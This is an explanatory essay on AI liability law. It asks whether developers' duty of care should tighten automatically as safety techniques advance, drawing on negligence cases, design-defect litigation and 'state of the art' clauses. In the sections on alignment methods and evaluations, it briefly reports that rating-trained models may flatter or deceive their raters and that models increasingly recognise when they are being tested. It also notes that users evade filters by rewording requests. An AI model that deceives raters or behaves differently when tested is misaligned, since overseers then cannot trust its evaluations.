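# Should better safety techniques automatically raise AI developers' duty of care?

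## What would it mean for the duty of care to rise with safety technology?

A duty of care is a legal obligation to take care not to harm other people. Drivers owe one to other road users, and doctors owe one to their patients. American tort law, the law of civil wrongs, gives everyone a general duty to take reasonable care against injuring people or damaging their property. *Tort Law and Frontier AI Governance* (van der Merwe, Ramakrishnan and Anderljung, 2024) points out that this duty covers developers of artificial intelligence (AI) without any new statute, though it remains to be seen how courts will define it for the makers of general-purpose models.

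Researchers regularly publish new ways to make AI systems less likely to cause harm, or to assess how likely harm is, but developers adopt only some of them. Casper and Mindermann (2026), in *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities*, write that existing methods could have prevented many recent AI incidents. They think developers' practices lag behind what researchers know how to do, and they want stronger incentives for developers to catch up. One such incentive would be a legal obligation that tightens automatically whenever a better technique appears. Many different rules would fit that description.

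### Duty, standard and breach

Negligence is the part of tort law that deals with careless harm. A person who sues for negligence has to establish, among other things, a duty, a standard of care and a breach, and people outside the law tend to confuse them. *The Prima-Facie Case for Negligence*, a student outline from Lewis & Clark Law School, treats duty as a yes-or-no question of whether the defendant owed this person any care. The standard of care is the level of care that the duty demands, by default whatever a reasonable and prudent person would do in the same circumstances. Breach means that the defendant's conduct fell short of that level. In the United States, a judge generally decides the duty and the standard of care, and a jury usually decides whether there was a breach.

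*Coburn v. City of Tucson* (1984) gives the clearest account of why the difference matters. A car killed a seven-year-old cyclist at a junction in Tucson, and his parents sued the city for leaving a large bush on the corner, where it blocked the view. The city replied that it had no duty to remove obstructions at intersections, and two lower courts agreed. The Arizona Supreme Court rejected that framing. It held that the city's duty was to keep its streets reasonably safe, and that whether this required cutting back a bush or installing a stop sign was a question about conduct. The court wrote that the "duty remains constant" while the conduct needed to fulfil it varies with the circumstances.

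The same goes for AI. It is loose talk to say that a new content filter creates "a duty to install the filter". The developer had a duty of reasonable care before anyone invented the filter and has the same duty afterwards. What may change is whether a reasonable developer would go without it. Strictly, even the wording of the standard ("reasonable care") stays put and only its content moves, but lawyers commonly describe this as a rise in the standard of care, and that is nearly always what people mean when they speak of the duty rising. (Where strict liability applies, the developer pays for the harm however careful it was, so the level of care drops out of the question.)

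Progress can occasionally affect whether a duty exists at all. In the England and Wales Court of Appeal's *Roe v Minister of Health* (1954), Lord Justice Denning said that the existence of a duty depends on what the defendant should foresee, so new knowledge about a danger could bring new people within its scope. Arizona's courts, by contrast, now consider foreseeability only when deciding breach and causation, not when deciding whether a duty exists. For AI, the uncertain area is misuse by third parties. Van der Merwe et al. expect that many courts will hear claims against developers who failed to guard against foreseeable misuse, but they note that some courts have shielded gun makers from comparable claims on policy grounds. A developer with that kind of protection would not lose it merely because someone had built a better safeguard.

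Policy documents also confuse the duty of care with the standard of care. The European Union's proposed AI Liability Directive, which the EU abandoned in early 2025, defined "duty of care" as "a required standard of conduct" (Kierans, Rittichier and colleagues, 2025, *Catastrophic Liability*), which makes the level of care part of the duty. American bills on children's online safety use the phrase similarly, to name a set of protections that platforms must provide. This usage is harmless as long as readers remember that a bigger "duty of care" in this sense usually means a stricter standard.

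Dean Ball, who writes on AI policy, says in Hyperdimensional's *How Should AI Liability Work* that lawyers have struggled to build negligence claims against software developers, partly because the developers' standard of care is hard to define. Tying that standard to progress in safety techniques would at least define it, though perhaps poorly.

### The techniques that might set the standard

*International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) defines alignment as a model's propensity to use its capabilities in line with human intentions, values or norms. Developers try to instil that propensity with alignment methods, which mostly involve training. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, people rate a model's answers and the developer trains the model towards the answers they preferred. In adversarial training, the developer gives the model hostile requests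 and trains it to refuse them. Both methods help, but both have known faults. For example, a model trained on human ratings may learn to win approval too well and flatter or deceive the people who rate it. Because an alignment method changes the model itself, a developer often cannot adopt a new one without further training.

A safeguard is a measure that blocks or limits harmful use or behaviour. Bengio and colleagues include training methods in the term, but in the narrower sense a safeguard is something a developer puts around a model. Content filters check users' requests and the model's answers. Monitoring software looks for accounts with signs of malicious use so that the developer can cut them off. Users can sometimes get past a single barrier by rewording a request or splitting it into innocent-looking steps, so developers often stack several, which engineers call defence in depth.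 Each layer adds a running cost because filters take extra computing power.

Evaluations are tests of what an AI system can do or tends to do. Some are fixed sets of questions, which AI researchers call benchmarks. (In law, a benchmark is the practice or performance against which a court judges a defendant.) In red-teaming, testers look for inputs that cause bad behaviour. In an uplift study, researchers compare how well two groups perform a task, one with access to a model and the other with only ordinary resources such as the internet. An evaluation helps a developer judge how much risk a system poses, but does not itself make the system safer. Its value depends on whether the system behaves similarly outside the test, and Bengio and colleagues report that models have increasingly learned to distinguish tests from ordinary use.

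### Preventable harm and foreseeable harm

The *Restatement (Third) of Torts*, an influential summary of American law, lists the main factors in deciding whether someone took reasonable care. Open Casebook's *Breach of Duty* gives these as the foreseeable likelihood of harm, its foreseeable severity, and the burden of precautions that would reduce it. Judges sometimes weigh them in a rough calculation known as the Hand formula. Better safety techniques can affect either the risk of harm or the burden of reducing it.

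Safety technology may lower the burden of precaution by preventing harm that nobody could prevent before, or by making an existing precaution much cheaper. A developer may reasonably decline a filter that doubles the cost of every answer. If the added cost later falls to a hundredth of that, declining it is much harder to justify, even though the danger and the filter are the same. This is the preventability channel, and most safeguards and alignment methods affect the duty of care through it.

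*Roe* illustrates the less obvious channel, foreseeability. On 13 October 1947, two men were paralysed from the waist down by spinal anaesthetic given for minor operations at a hospital in Chesterfield. The hospital had stored the glass ampoules of anaesthetic in phenol, a disinfectant, which seeped in through cracks too fine to see. A strong dye in the phenol would have exposed the leak, and Lord Justice Somervell observed that this precaution would have required no more of the anaesthetist than "the speaking of a sentence". The court still found no negligence, because competent anaesthetists in 1947 did not know that invisible cracks were possible. Denning refused to "look at the 1947 accident with 1954 spectacles". But a leading textbook warned against the practice in 1951, and he said that a hospital that carried on after the warning could not complain if a court found it negligent.

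So a defendant may have no duty to take a precaution, even one that is available and almost free, until the danger is known. AI developers can learn of a danger from evaluations, much as anaesthetists did from the textbook. Bengio and colleagues report that several companies released models in 2025 with additional safeguards because tests before release could not rule out that the models would meaningfully help novices develop biological weapons. A company with such a result would have trouble arguing later that this kind of misuse was unforeseeable. *Operational Agency* (2026) states that courts in product cases admit a company's own safety reports and risk analyses as proof of what it knew or could foresee.

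Early chatbot litigation already turns partly on knowledge. In *Garcia v. Character Technologies*, a mother alleges that a roleplaying chatbot contributed to her son's suicide. According to the AI governance group Fathom, the court let her negligence claim proceed on the allegation that the developers knew of the product's inherent risks and released it anyway. In a separate case against OpenAI over a killing and a suicide, a federal judge remarked that failure-to-warn claims depend on the specific risks known to the defendants, and that those may differ between self-harm and harm to others, as the Daily Journal's *OpenAI federal wrongful death suit over chatbot role won't be halted* (2026) reports. (He was deciding whether the case should wait for parallel state proceedings, so the remark settles nothing about what OpenAI owed.)

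A developer cannot escape its duty of care simply by not looking for risks. *Law at the Speed of AI* (2026) stresses that foreseeability is an objective test, based on what a reasonable person in the developer's position would have foreseen. If competent developers would have run a given evaluation, a court can treat its likely result as something the developer should have known. But a good evaluation may also show that a feared harm is improbable and that an expensive precaution against it is unnecessary.

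### What "automatically" leaves open

The duty of care would rise automatically if it rose without a new decision by a legislature, an agency or a court. A lawmaker writing such a rule would have to settle at least three questions that the word "automatically" leaves open.

The duty could rise when a technique is published, when it is proven to work, when any developer first uses it, or when its use becomes common across the industry. In *Roe*, Denning was ready to treat a warning in a leading textbook as enough. But American publications had already mentioned colouring the disinfectant, and some British hospitals were dyeing theirs, and neither fact counted against the anaesthetist. Somervell thought it "obviously" wrong to infer negligence merely from what some other hospitals did. Common use is the more familiar trigger. *Law at the Speed of AI* notes that the standard set by professional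 peers shifts as a profession takes up a tool. The choice of trigger matters a great deal for AI because months or years can separate a paper from general use. An early trigger would catch developers who ignore good work, but it would also bind developers to techniques that nobody has tried at scale.

Someone also has to declare that the event has happened. A court can do it, but only after someone has suffered harm and sued. Van der Merwe and his co-authors warn that judgment may come years or even decades after filing, and that most viable claims settle first. An agency can set a date in advance. Australia made automatic emergency braking compulsory for new models of light vehicle from March 2023 and for all new light vehicles from March 2025, so every manufacturer knew when the obligation would start. But a duty that rises because an agency decides it should does not rise automatically.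 Relying on a standards body is partly automatic. If a statute tells developers to follow the current edition of a technical standard, no official has to act when the edition changes, though a committee does. Fathom favours a similar arrangement, in which experts constantly update the standards of care, because it doubts that lay juries looking back over several years can set them well.

The duty of care can also rise without anyone deciding to raise it. Diamantis (2025), in *Reasonable AI*, proposes that a court should call an AI system negligent if it causes injury more often than the average for all actors, human and AI, engaged in the same activity. Suppose that human drivers cause four accidents per million miles and AI drivers cause two. While AI systems drive a tenth of all miles, the combined rate is 3.8, and a system that causes 3.5 would pass. Once they drive half of all miles,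 the combined rate is 3, and a court applying the same test would find that system negligent. The method needs countable harms and a shared activity in which to count them. Driving offers both, but a general-purpose chatbot mostly does not.

The last question is whether the standard can fall again. *Roe* is an awkward case for anyone who wants a standard that can only rise because they fear that companies will lobby for looser rules. The hospital had adopted the phenol bath as a safety improvement, to guard against a real risk of infection, and it paralysed the patients. If such a standard had made the bath required practice in 1947, hospitals would have had to go on using it after 1951. The same could happen with AI evaluations. Casper and Mindermann say that models' awareness of being tested erodes trust in the validity of some assessments, so a rule that still required a discredited test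 would produce paperwork and false comfort.

A hypothetical case shows how these choices affect liability. In January a university team publishes a filter that stops most requests for help with writing malicious software. One large developer installs it in March, independent testers confirm in June that it works, and by October most of the industry uses it. A small company called Tern never installs it, and in April a criminal uses Tern's chatbot to write a program that wipes a clinic's records. Tern was below the standard in April if the trigger is publication or first adoption, but not if the trigger is proof that the filter works or common adoption. If the rule binds only when an agency lists the filter, and the agency does so in December, Tern met the standard in April regardless of which event prompted the listing. If a court decides, Tern may learn the answer several years later. Suppose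 that researchers then find, the following February, a simple rewording that defeats the filter every time. Under a ratchet, a regulator could still fine Tern the next month for lacking the filter, even though a victim would struggle to prove that its absence caused any harm.

Existing law offers four ways to link a legal duty to advancing technology. Under negligence law, a court decides after the harm what a reasonable developer would have done at the time, and it treats industry custom as evidence but is not bound by it. "State of the art" clauses tie an obligation to the best techniques at a given time, although laws differ on whether those techniques must be proven in use, available or only known to science. Under best-available-technology rules, regulators base the required performance on what the best techniques in practical use achieve at a bearable cost. Feasibility rules require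 an industry to reduce risk as far as is technically and economically possible. The related "reasonably practicable" test, which comes from British law, requires a precaution unless its cost is grossly disproportionate to the risk it removes.

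## Does negligence law already demand better precautions as they appear?

In March 1928 the tugs *Montrose* and *T.J. Hooper* left Virginia for New York, towing coal barges. An easterly gale caught them off the New Jersey coast, and two of the barges sank. Radio stations had forecast strengthening winds, and the master of another northbound tow heard the forecast and took shelter. The masters of the *Montrose* and the *Hooper* missed it because the radio sets they had brought on board themselves didn't work. The tugs' owner had neither supplied nor checked the sets.

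In *The T.J. Hooper* (1932), a federal appeals court in New York considered whether a tug owner should have provided working radios. Judge Learned Hand accepted that only one coastal line supplied its tugs with receivers, so the owner could fairly say that providing them was not the custom of the trade. The trial judge had found radio use almost universal because so many masters carried their own sets, but Hand did not rely on that finding. He held the owner liable anyway, because a suitable receiver cost little, worked reliably if maintained, and could warn a master of weather he could not yet see. Hurwitz and Lu (2026), in *An Initial Assessment of Standards in Technology Tort Litigation*, call the decision the canonical starting point on industry custom and quote Hand's remark that a whole trade "may have unduly lagged in the adoption of new and available devices". Hand also wrote that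 courts must in the end say what care requires.

American courts have long been able to hold a firm to a better precaution before its rivals adopt it. But the radio was a proven device that any tug owner could buy, so Hand did not need to consider inventions still in the laboratory. His ruling also came four years after the barges sank.

### The Hand formula

Hand put the reasoning behind such decisions into algebra in *United States v. Carroll Towing* (1947), after a barge broke loose in New York Harbor while its attendant was ashore. A defendant who omits adequate precautions has been careless if their burden (B) is less than the probability of an accident (P) multiplied by the loss if it happens (L), or B < P × L.

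Taken literally, the formula applies only to precautions that remove the whole risk. Few do, so economists restate it at the margin. A firm should keep adding care as long as each extra unit costs less than the expected harm it prevents. If x is the amount of care, the firm should choose x to minimize B(x) + P(x)L, the sum of precaution costs and expected losses. At that point B′(x) = −P′(x)L, so the last dollar spent on care prevents exactly a dollar of expected harm. For a single device, the test becomes B < ΔP × L, where ΔP is how much the device lowers the probability of harm.

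Suppose a chatbot has a 2% chance each year of causing a $40 million loss, and a filter would cut that chance to 0.5%. The filter would prevent 1.5% of $40 million, or $600,000 of expected harm a year. If it costs $2 million a year to run, the developer can reasonably do without it. If cheaper computing later cuts the cost to $400,000, doing without it becomes careless, even though no legislature, agency or court has acted. A better estimate of the probability can have the same effect. If a new evaluation shows that the annual chance is 8%, and the filter still removes three-quarters of it, the filter prevents $2.4 million of expected harm a year and is worth having even at $2 million a year.

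A new technique can raise the level of safety that the law requires while making an older technique unnecessary. Before the filter became affordable, a monitoring system that halved the original 2% risk would have prevented $400,000 of expected harm, so the developer should have bought it at $250,000 a year. With the filter in place, the remaining risk is only 0.5%, so the same system would prevent just $100,000 of expected harm and is no longer worth its price.

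In practice, judges usually tell juries to consider reasonable care and don't mention the formula. Nobody has a reliable estimate of P, the chance that a given model will help someone cause a disaster. If estimates differ by a factor of a hundred, the formula will support almost any answer. A court then needs firmer evidence of what was reasonable, and it usually looks at what other firms were doing.

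### The pull of custom

Hand conceded in *The T.J. Hooper* that "in most cases reasonable prudence is in fact common prudence". If most of a trade takes a precaution, that is good evidence that it works at a bearable cost, while a jury may suspect that a precaution hardly anyone takes costs too much or does too little. Hurwitz and Lu write that the law treats custom as "a floor of knowledge, not as a ceiling of obligation". A firm therefore cannot plead ignorance of what its competitors know, and it may still be negligent even if it takes the same precautions they do.

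In practice this makes it much more dangerous to lag behind an industry than to lag along with it. A plaintiff suing a lone laggard can call a competitor's engineer to explain how easily the precaution works. A plaintiff suing over something that nobody does has to persuade the jury that an entire trade is careless. (Gideon Parchomovsky and Alex Stein argue that the pull of custom also discourages firms from trying unconventional precautions.)

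Medicine is an exception because custom normally sets the standard of care there. But a new technique can still spread quickly once doctors fear being sued for not using it. Wilhelm Röntgen demonstrated medical X-rays in 1895. Most doctors were slow to trust them, and malpractice law gave them little reason to hurry because it defers to established practice. But Hurwitz and Lu recount that courts began admitting X-ray photographs as evidence in 1897, and that surgeons were soon advised to take them in difficult cases, if only to protect themselves. X-rays then became standard practice, and so part of the legal standard of care.

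Many customary practices are eventually written into company policies, engineering associations' standards or regulations. Hurwitz and Lu surveyed reported American decisions in technology cases to see how courts treat these documents. They describe the pool of decisions as relatively small and left out unreported ones. Because most disputes settle and juries give no reasons, the survey is better evidence of how judges reason than of how often either side wins.

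They sort the decisions first by legal theory (negligence or products liability) and then by what a party wants to prove with the standard. A plaintiff may offer a standard to show that a safer design was feasible or that the industry already knew of a danger. A defendant may offer one to show that its precautions were reasonable or to resist punitive damages. The remaining categories concern how much weight the standard deserves: who wrote it, whether it applies to the defendant, whether it existed before the accident, and whether an expert can connect it to the facts by a reliable method. Workplace safety rules often cause trouble because they tell employers what to do, but plaintiffs often cite them against machine manufacturers.

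Hurwitz and Lu find that across railways, cars, medical devices and digital platforms, compliance with a standard is almost never conclusive proof of care, and noncompliance is rarely enough by itself to prove carelessness. The exceptions arise mostly where a legislature or regulator has given a standard legal force. Under negligence per se, for instance, breaking a safety statute can be enough to prove carelessness.

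*Benavides v. Tesla*, a case over a fatal crash involving the company's Autopilot system, shows how little a standard may settle. Tesla wanted to cite an engineering society's classification of driving automation, under which its system was "level 2" and needed constant supervision by the driver. The plaintiffs asked the judge to keep the document out, and she refused. The jury still ordered Tesla to pay more than $240 million in August 2025. (The document only classifies systems, so it could never have shown that this one was safe.)

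Hurwitz and Lu expect AI standards to be used in the same way, to support expert witnesses and to show what was feasible. They add that AI is unusual because committees are writing its standards before the industry has settled engineering practices or much experience of accidents. Courts have even less reason to defer to such standards. Even if a committee revised an AI standard every month, the legal standard of care would not automatically change, though lawyers could present each revision to a jury as new evidence.

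### Reasonable alternative designs

People injured by a product can also sue over its design. The *Restatement (Third) of Torts* calls a design defective if a "reasonable alternative design" would have reduced the product's foreseeable risks and leaving that design out makes the product not reasonably safe. In effect, this applies the Hand formula to product design. The plaintiff identifies a change the maker could have made, and the court asks whether the extra safety was worth the cost and drawbacks.

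California uses a similar test. Justice Groban (2026), in *Gilead Tenofovir Cases*, describes it as weighing the gravity and likelihood of the danger against the feasibility, cost and potential drawbacks of a safer alternative. For most products, though not prescription drugs, a plaintiff can use this test without proving the maker was negligent. The jury judges the design on the scientific evidence available when the maker distributed the product. Techniques invented later raise separate questions.

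Design-defect law therefore lets plaintiffs argue directly that a new safety technique has become required. Recent cases over driver-assistance technology show how far courts may accept that argument.

In 2020 a truck travelling at more than 55 miles per hour ran into the back of Lupe Ortiz's car at a red light and killed her. Her family claimed that the manufacturer, Daimler, should have equipped the truck with its collision-avoidance system, according to FindLaw's *Ortiz v. Daimler Truck North America LLC*. Daimler already offered the system as an option, according to Bowman and Brooke's *California Court of Appeal Rules Against Manufacturer on ADAS Claim* (2025). The trial judge dismissed the suit, treating the crash as the truck driver's fault. On 24 June 2025 the Court of Appeal revived it, as Legal Newsline reported, and held that a jury could consider both the strict liability claim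 and the claim of negligent design. The court held only that a jury might reasonably find that this truck should have had the system, not that every truck must have it.

Carmakers, other manufacturers and a tort reform association urged the California Supreme Court to review the decision in *Ortiz v. Daimler Trucks North America LLC* (Evangelis, 2025). The International Center for Law & Economics (ICLE) also asked for review, arguing that no product can be perfectly safe and that trying to make one perfectly safe often reduces safety in other respects.

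The California Supreme Court has not itself decided *Ortiz*. Daimler's petition appears in the court's *Matters scheduled for consideration at the petition conference of 10/15/2025* (2025). The case is not on the court's list of civil cases under review as of 24 July (California Supreme Court, 2026), but its absence does not establish what happened to the petition.

Courts elsewhere have been less receptive. In *Maywald v. Toyota*, the driver of a 2019 Toyota 4Runner fell asleep, crossed the centre line and hit another vehicle. The injured people argued that the car was defective because it had no lane-departure warning. The Arizona Supreme Court (2026) ruled on 7 July that such plaintiffs must prove both that a product was defective and that the defect made it unreasonably dangerous. Bowman and Brooke's *Arizona Supreme Court Issues Major Products Liability Case* reports that the court found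 unanimously for Toyota. A New Jersey appeal court reached a similar result over a 2016 Honda CR-V without lane-keeping technology. According to *New Theories of Liability Against Vehicle Manufacturers Based on Advanced Safety Features*, the court thought that safe driving at the time still depended on the driver's diligence, and it saw gaps in the evidence that the missing systems would have switched on in those circumstances or prevented the crash.

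Many claims over AI safeguards would have the same gap. A victim has to show that the missing filter would probably have stopped this particular user, who might have reworded the request.

A California jury also sided with the manufacturer in *Kim v. Toyota* (2018), in which a couple argued that stability control would have prevented the crash of their pickup. The state's Supreme Court upheld the verdict, according to Legal Newsline's *California Supreme Court upholds ruling in Toyota's favor*. The court allowed evidence of industry custom in design cases, depending on what a party offers it to prove. So a jury may hear that no competitor did any better, even when it is deciding whether a product was defective and the maker's carefulness is supposed to be irrelevant.

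### A duty to hurry the safer product?

Daimler could have fitted its system when it built the truck that hit Ortiz. The litigation against the drug company Gilead Sciences, by contrast, concerned a safer product that was not yet ready to sell.

In 2001 American regulators approved Gilead's HIV drug TDF, which can damage the kidneys and bones. Gilead was also studying a related compound, TAF, and ran a 14-day trial in which 20 people took TAF and 10 took TDF. In 2004 it announced that it had stopped developing TAF because the two drugs did not seem different enough. It resumed work in 2010 and won approval for TAF in 2015. Patients who say that TDF injured them allege that Gilead knew TAF was safer and shelved it to protect sales until TDF's patent had nearly run out. Gilead denies both claims.

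The patients conceded that TDF was not defective but complained that Gilead had been unreasonably slow to offer something better. In 2024 a Court of Appeal let their negligence claim proceed, according to Justia's *Gilead Tenofovir Cases*. The court reasoned that a manufacturer's duty of care can go beyond avoiding defects if the manufacturer has invented an alternative that it knows is safer and at least as effective.

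The California Supreme Court reversed that decision on 3 August 2026, with one justice dissenting. Groban, writing for the majority, doubted that a maker can ever be negligent over a product that is not defective, but left the question open. He held that even if such a duty exists, courts should make an exception for a drug that has not yet gone through large-scale human trials or won approval.

His main reason was that Gilead could not have known what the patients said it knew. Only about a third of drugs that enter the second of three testing phases reach the third, and only 25 to 30 percent of those then move towards approval. A two-week study of 30 people could not show that TAF was safer for patients who would take it for years. Even if TAF had passed its trials, a regulator would have had to approve it and doctors to prescribe it, and the plaintiffs accepted that some doctors and patients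 prefer TDF. Groban thought this chain of events too speculative to link a delay in developing TAF to an injury years later.

Groban also worried about the cost, since Gilead had estimated that finishing the trials and bringing TAF to market would take about $100 million. He worried too that a company facing such a duty might avoid early research on alternatives, in case a promising result later became evidence against it. And he could not find a clear point when the duty would begin, since a drug might count as "invented" when a chemist first thinks of it, when a laboratory makes it, or when someone tests it on animals or people.

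Justice Evans would have let a jury decide what Gilead knew. As Groban summarises her view, liability for unreasonable delay would not deter companies from developing drugs, and patents weaken the usual commercial reasons to replace an older product with a safer one. The majority replied that she had cited no case from any state imposing liability on such a theory.

The decision is unusual because it treats the problem as one of duty. In *Coburn*, the Tucson case about the bush at the junction, the duty stayed constant and the dispute was about what care required. Under that approach, a jury would weigh a promising new drug along with the other facts. Groban instead removed the category of claims from the jury because he believed that the prospect of such trials would distort research.

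The decision's reach is uncertain. Gibson Dunn's *California Supreme Court Rejects a “Duty to Innovate” for Drug Manufacturers* stresses that the reasoning depends heavily on TAF being untested and unapproved at the time. (Evangelis, who wrote for the carmakers in *Ortiz*, is a lawyer at the same firm.) Groban warned that the plaintiffs' theory could make a carmaker liable for not offering automatic braking sooner, even if its cars were not defective, but he expressly decided nothing about other industries and left ordinary negligent design claims untouched. The Ortiz family say the truck was defective, so the ruling does not directly defeat their case.

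A proven device also does not automatically become compulsory. Groban cites *Verdugo v. Target* (2014), in which the same court declined to require Target to keep defibrillators in its shops, partly because buying and maintaining them and training staff would be more than a minor burden. But Target had not caused the cardiac arrest, whereas Daimler made the truck. AI developers are closer to Daimler in this respect, since they built the source of the risk.

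An AI developer that runs a good filter in its expensive product and omits it from the cheap one is in roughly Daimler's position. A developer with a training method that looked promising in one small experiment is closer to Gilead's. But a victim might have a stronger case against the AI developer than the patients had against Gilead, because no regulator has to approve a new training method and no doctor has to prescribe it. The main uncertainty would be whether the method worked at scale, and a developer can often test that much faster than a drug company can run a trial.

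### Reasonable care for AI developers

Choi (2024), in *Negligence Liability for AI Developers*, applies the ordinary standard of reasonable care to the people who build AI systems. The standard is objective, so even an unpaid hobbyist would have to know everything that a reasonably prudent AI modeller knows, and ignorance of a commonly used technique would be no excuse. Following industry practice would not be enough if the whole industry took too little care, which is Hand's point about the tugs. But Choi does not think a reasonable modeller has to adopt cutting-edge research, especially if it is not well established in practice.

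This implies a delay between a technique's publication and any legal duty to use it. Tern, the small company in the earlier example, would probably have met Choi's standard in April, when one large competitor had installed the new filter and no independent group had tested it. By October, when the filter was proven and most of the industry used it, Tern would have had little defence. The tug owner lost in 1932 even though only one line supplied radios. By then, everyone knew that radios worked. Proof that a technique works may therefore matter more than the number of firms that have adopted it.

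Choi doubts more broadly that AI has any agreed body of reasonable practice. Software engineers have tried for decades to define reasonable development and have split into factions, with little evidence that any one approach is safer than the others. If the experts disagree that much, a jury has no settled practice to compare the defendant's conduct with. Holding developers to a higher standard, such as the "utmost care" that the law expects of innkeepers and railways, would not help, because nobody can define more than reasonable care without first knowing what reasonable care involves.

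He sees some grounds for optimism because commercial AI developers form a fairly small community and use similar methods, so they may agree on more than software engineers in general do. But he also points to the AI Risk Management Framework from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, which lists broad principles such as safety and fairness, leaves the thresholds to human judgment, and acknowledges that experts don't agree on how to measure these qualities. Two years later, Hurwitz and Lu still place AI in a "pre-standard phase", in which plaintiffs say that a missing safeguard was negligent and developers answer that no accepted standard requires it. They expect courts to give such frameworks more weight as developers build them into their ordinary work.

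Choi suggests that courts might instead hold AI developers to customary care, as they do doctors and lawyers. A developer would then be liable only for departing from an established practice, and could follow a minority school of thought without being negligent. Expert witnesses would have to explain the industry's customs in open court, which would make those customs more public. Victims could still win without expert testimony if a practice was so plainly unacceptable that the fault needed no explanation.

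A customary-care standard would suit a field in which competent people disagree, but courts would lose most of the power Hand used against the tug owner to find a customary practice negligent. If no developer adopted a cheap and effective safeguard, people harmed by its absence would generally lose their lawsuits. Developers would also have a legal reason not to adopt it first, since doing so could help make it customary.

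## What do "state of the art" clauses require?

Under negligence law, a developer learns what reasonable care required only after somebody has been hurt and a court has ruled. A legislature can instead set the standard in advance by requiring firms to keep up with the "state of the art". Such a clause doesn't name a technique, so what it requires can change without an amendment. A duty to use state-of-the-art encryption, for example, would require better encryption in 2026 than it did in 2016, whereas a 2016 statute that prescribed a particular method would have bound firms to that method until the legislature amended it.

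Germany's Federal Office for Information Security, the BSI, explains the popularity of the phrase by the fact that technology develops faster than legislation. To find the state of the art at a given moment, it looks to national and international standards or to examples that have succeeded in practice. It thinks a general and conclusive description is impossible, because the necessary measures differ from case to case. European Union (EU) legislators seem to agree. Schmitz, in *Conceptualising the Legal Notion of ‘State of the Art’*, finds the phrase in EU laws on medical devices, radio equipment, machinery and IT security, and no standard definition in any of them. (It also appears in a defence for manufacturers of defective products, which raises different questions.)

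### The Kalkar ladder

Interpretations of the phrase usually start with a German dispute over a nuclear reactor. In December 1972 the authorities granted a first partial permit for a fast breeder reactor at Kalkar, and the owner of a farm within a mile of the site sued. Germany's Atomic Energy Act allowed a licence only if the operator took every necessary precaution "in the light of existing scientific knowledge and technology". The regional administrative court thought that parliament should have set more concrete criteria for a plant that would handle plutonium, and it referred the question to a higher court.

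The Federal Constitutional Court upheld the wording in *Kalkar Case 1* (1978). It also compared three phrases that a legislature might use, each tying the law more closely to the forefront of research than the last. Lawyers now treat the three phrases as a hierarchy.

"Generally accepted rules of technology" is the least demanding standard. An agency or court need only find out what most practising technicians think. Schmitz adds that the method must have been proven in practice, though it need not be the best available, and that German law presumes, unless proven otherwise, that published technical standards such as the country's DIN norms reflect these rules. Cost rarely needs separate attention at this level, because a method that most practitioners can't afford is unlikely to be generally accepted. The judges noted that this standard has the drawback of making the law lag behind developing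 technology.

The "state of the art" is the middle standard. A method doesn't have to be generally recognized or proven in practice to meet it, so a firm can be required to use a method before most of its competitors do. The agency or court must still be satisfied that the method is effective and available. Schmitz says that a technique regularly reaches this level when it comes onto the market. The test is objective, so it doesn't vary with a firm's wealth. Cost is considered under the surrounding words, which usually require "appropriate" or "proportionate" measures.

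The strictest standard is the "state of science and technology", which the Atomic Energy Act used. It requires the precautions that the latest scientific knowledge shows are necessary, even if nobody can build them yet. Practitioners need not have accepted them, and cost has almost no role. The judges read the Act as requiring the best possible protection, with the probability of an accident kept as low as possible and less probability tolerated where the potential harm is graver. According to the full German judgment, the authorities must refuse the licence if engineers cannot yet build a necessary precaution. The Act still allowed some residual risk, because nobody can rule out every future accident with absolute certainty.

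The Federal Constitutional Court defended open wording as a safety measure in its own right. It held that rigid rules would be "regression at the expense of safety" because they would hold back both technical development and protection. It also acknowledged a drawback, which is that a legislature using such terms leaves agencies, and courts if somebody sues, to decide what they require. The judges ruled only that parliament could delegate in this way and did not decide which precautions the Kalkar reactor needed.

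Techniques move along the ladder without any official act. In a life cycle that Schmitz cites from TeleTrusT, a German IT security association, a measure starts as a research result, becomes state of the art when it reaches the market, and joins the generally accepted rules as its use spreads. If it then loses recognition, firms can no longer rely on it. A "state of the art" clause can therefore drop old measures as well as add new ones. It would have stopped requiring the phenol bath in *Roe* once doctors knew its danger.

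German sources disagree about how much practical proof the "state of the art" requires. The University of Wuppertal's *Stand der Technik und Verhältnismäßigkeit*, which deals with workplace safety, describes it as a stage of development that firms have already tested successfully, and identifies it by comparing the solutions in use. That is stricter than the Kalkar judges' version. Germany's emissions law falls somewhere between the two. It requires that a technique appear suitable in practice, and gives special weight to comparable methods that have been used successfully.

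This disagreement matters for AI safety because a training method may work well in a published experiment before anyone uses it in a product. On the Wuppertal account, such a method does not yet count as state of the art, while the Kalkar wording leaves room to argue that it does. Market launch is also a difficult test to apply, because AI developers rarely sell their safety methods to each other. Some publish their methods for anyone to copy. Others keep them in-house, and a competitor can hardly be at fault for not using those.

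### The GDPR: state of the art weighed with cost

The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), officially *Regulation (EU) 2016/679 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2016), applies a "state of the art" clause to nearly every organisation in the EU that handles personal data. Article 32 requires these organisations to ensure "a level of security appropriate to the risk". When choosing security measures, they must consider the state of the art, the costs of implementation, the nature and purposes of their data processing, and the likelihood and severity of harm to people. The article's examples of suitable measures include encryption and a process for regularly testing whether the measures work.

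"Taking into account" the state of the art is a weaker requirement than "meeting" it, because the state of the art is only one of several things to weigh. A club with a mailing list can reasonably do less than a hospital with patient records. This weighing resembles the Hand formula, except that a regulator can enforce the result before anyone is harmed.

Article 25 requires a similar weighing when an organisation designs its systems, and it specifies when the duty applies, which Article 32 does not. According to *CHAPTER IV Controller and processor*, the duty applies when the organisation decides how it will process data and again "at the time of the processing itself". A design that met the duty at launch may therefore fall short of it later.

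The European Data Protection Board, which brings together Europe's data protection regulators, uses the Kalkar ladder in its *Guidelines 4/2019 on Article 25 Data Protection by Design and by Default* (2020). It places the state of the art on the middle rung, as whatever exists in the market and is most effective for the purpose. It calls this a "dynamic concept" and expects organisations to stay informed about technical progress. An organisation that fails to keep up may therefore break the law without having changed anything. The Board applies the same reasoning to staff training and internal policies, since weaknesses there can undermine good technology.

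Schmitz accepts that high costs can justify departing from the state of the art, but the Board's guidelines are stricter. An organisation may consider cost when deciding how to protect people's data, and may choose the cheaper of two effective measures, but cost is not "a ground to not implement" protection at all. On this view, a firm that cannot afford to process data lawfully should not process it. The guidelines do not bind courts, but the regulators who wrote them also investigate and fine organisations.

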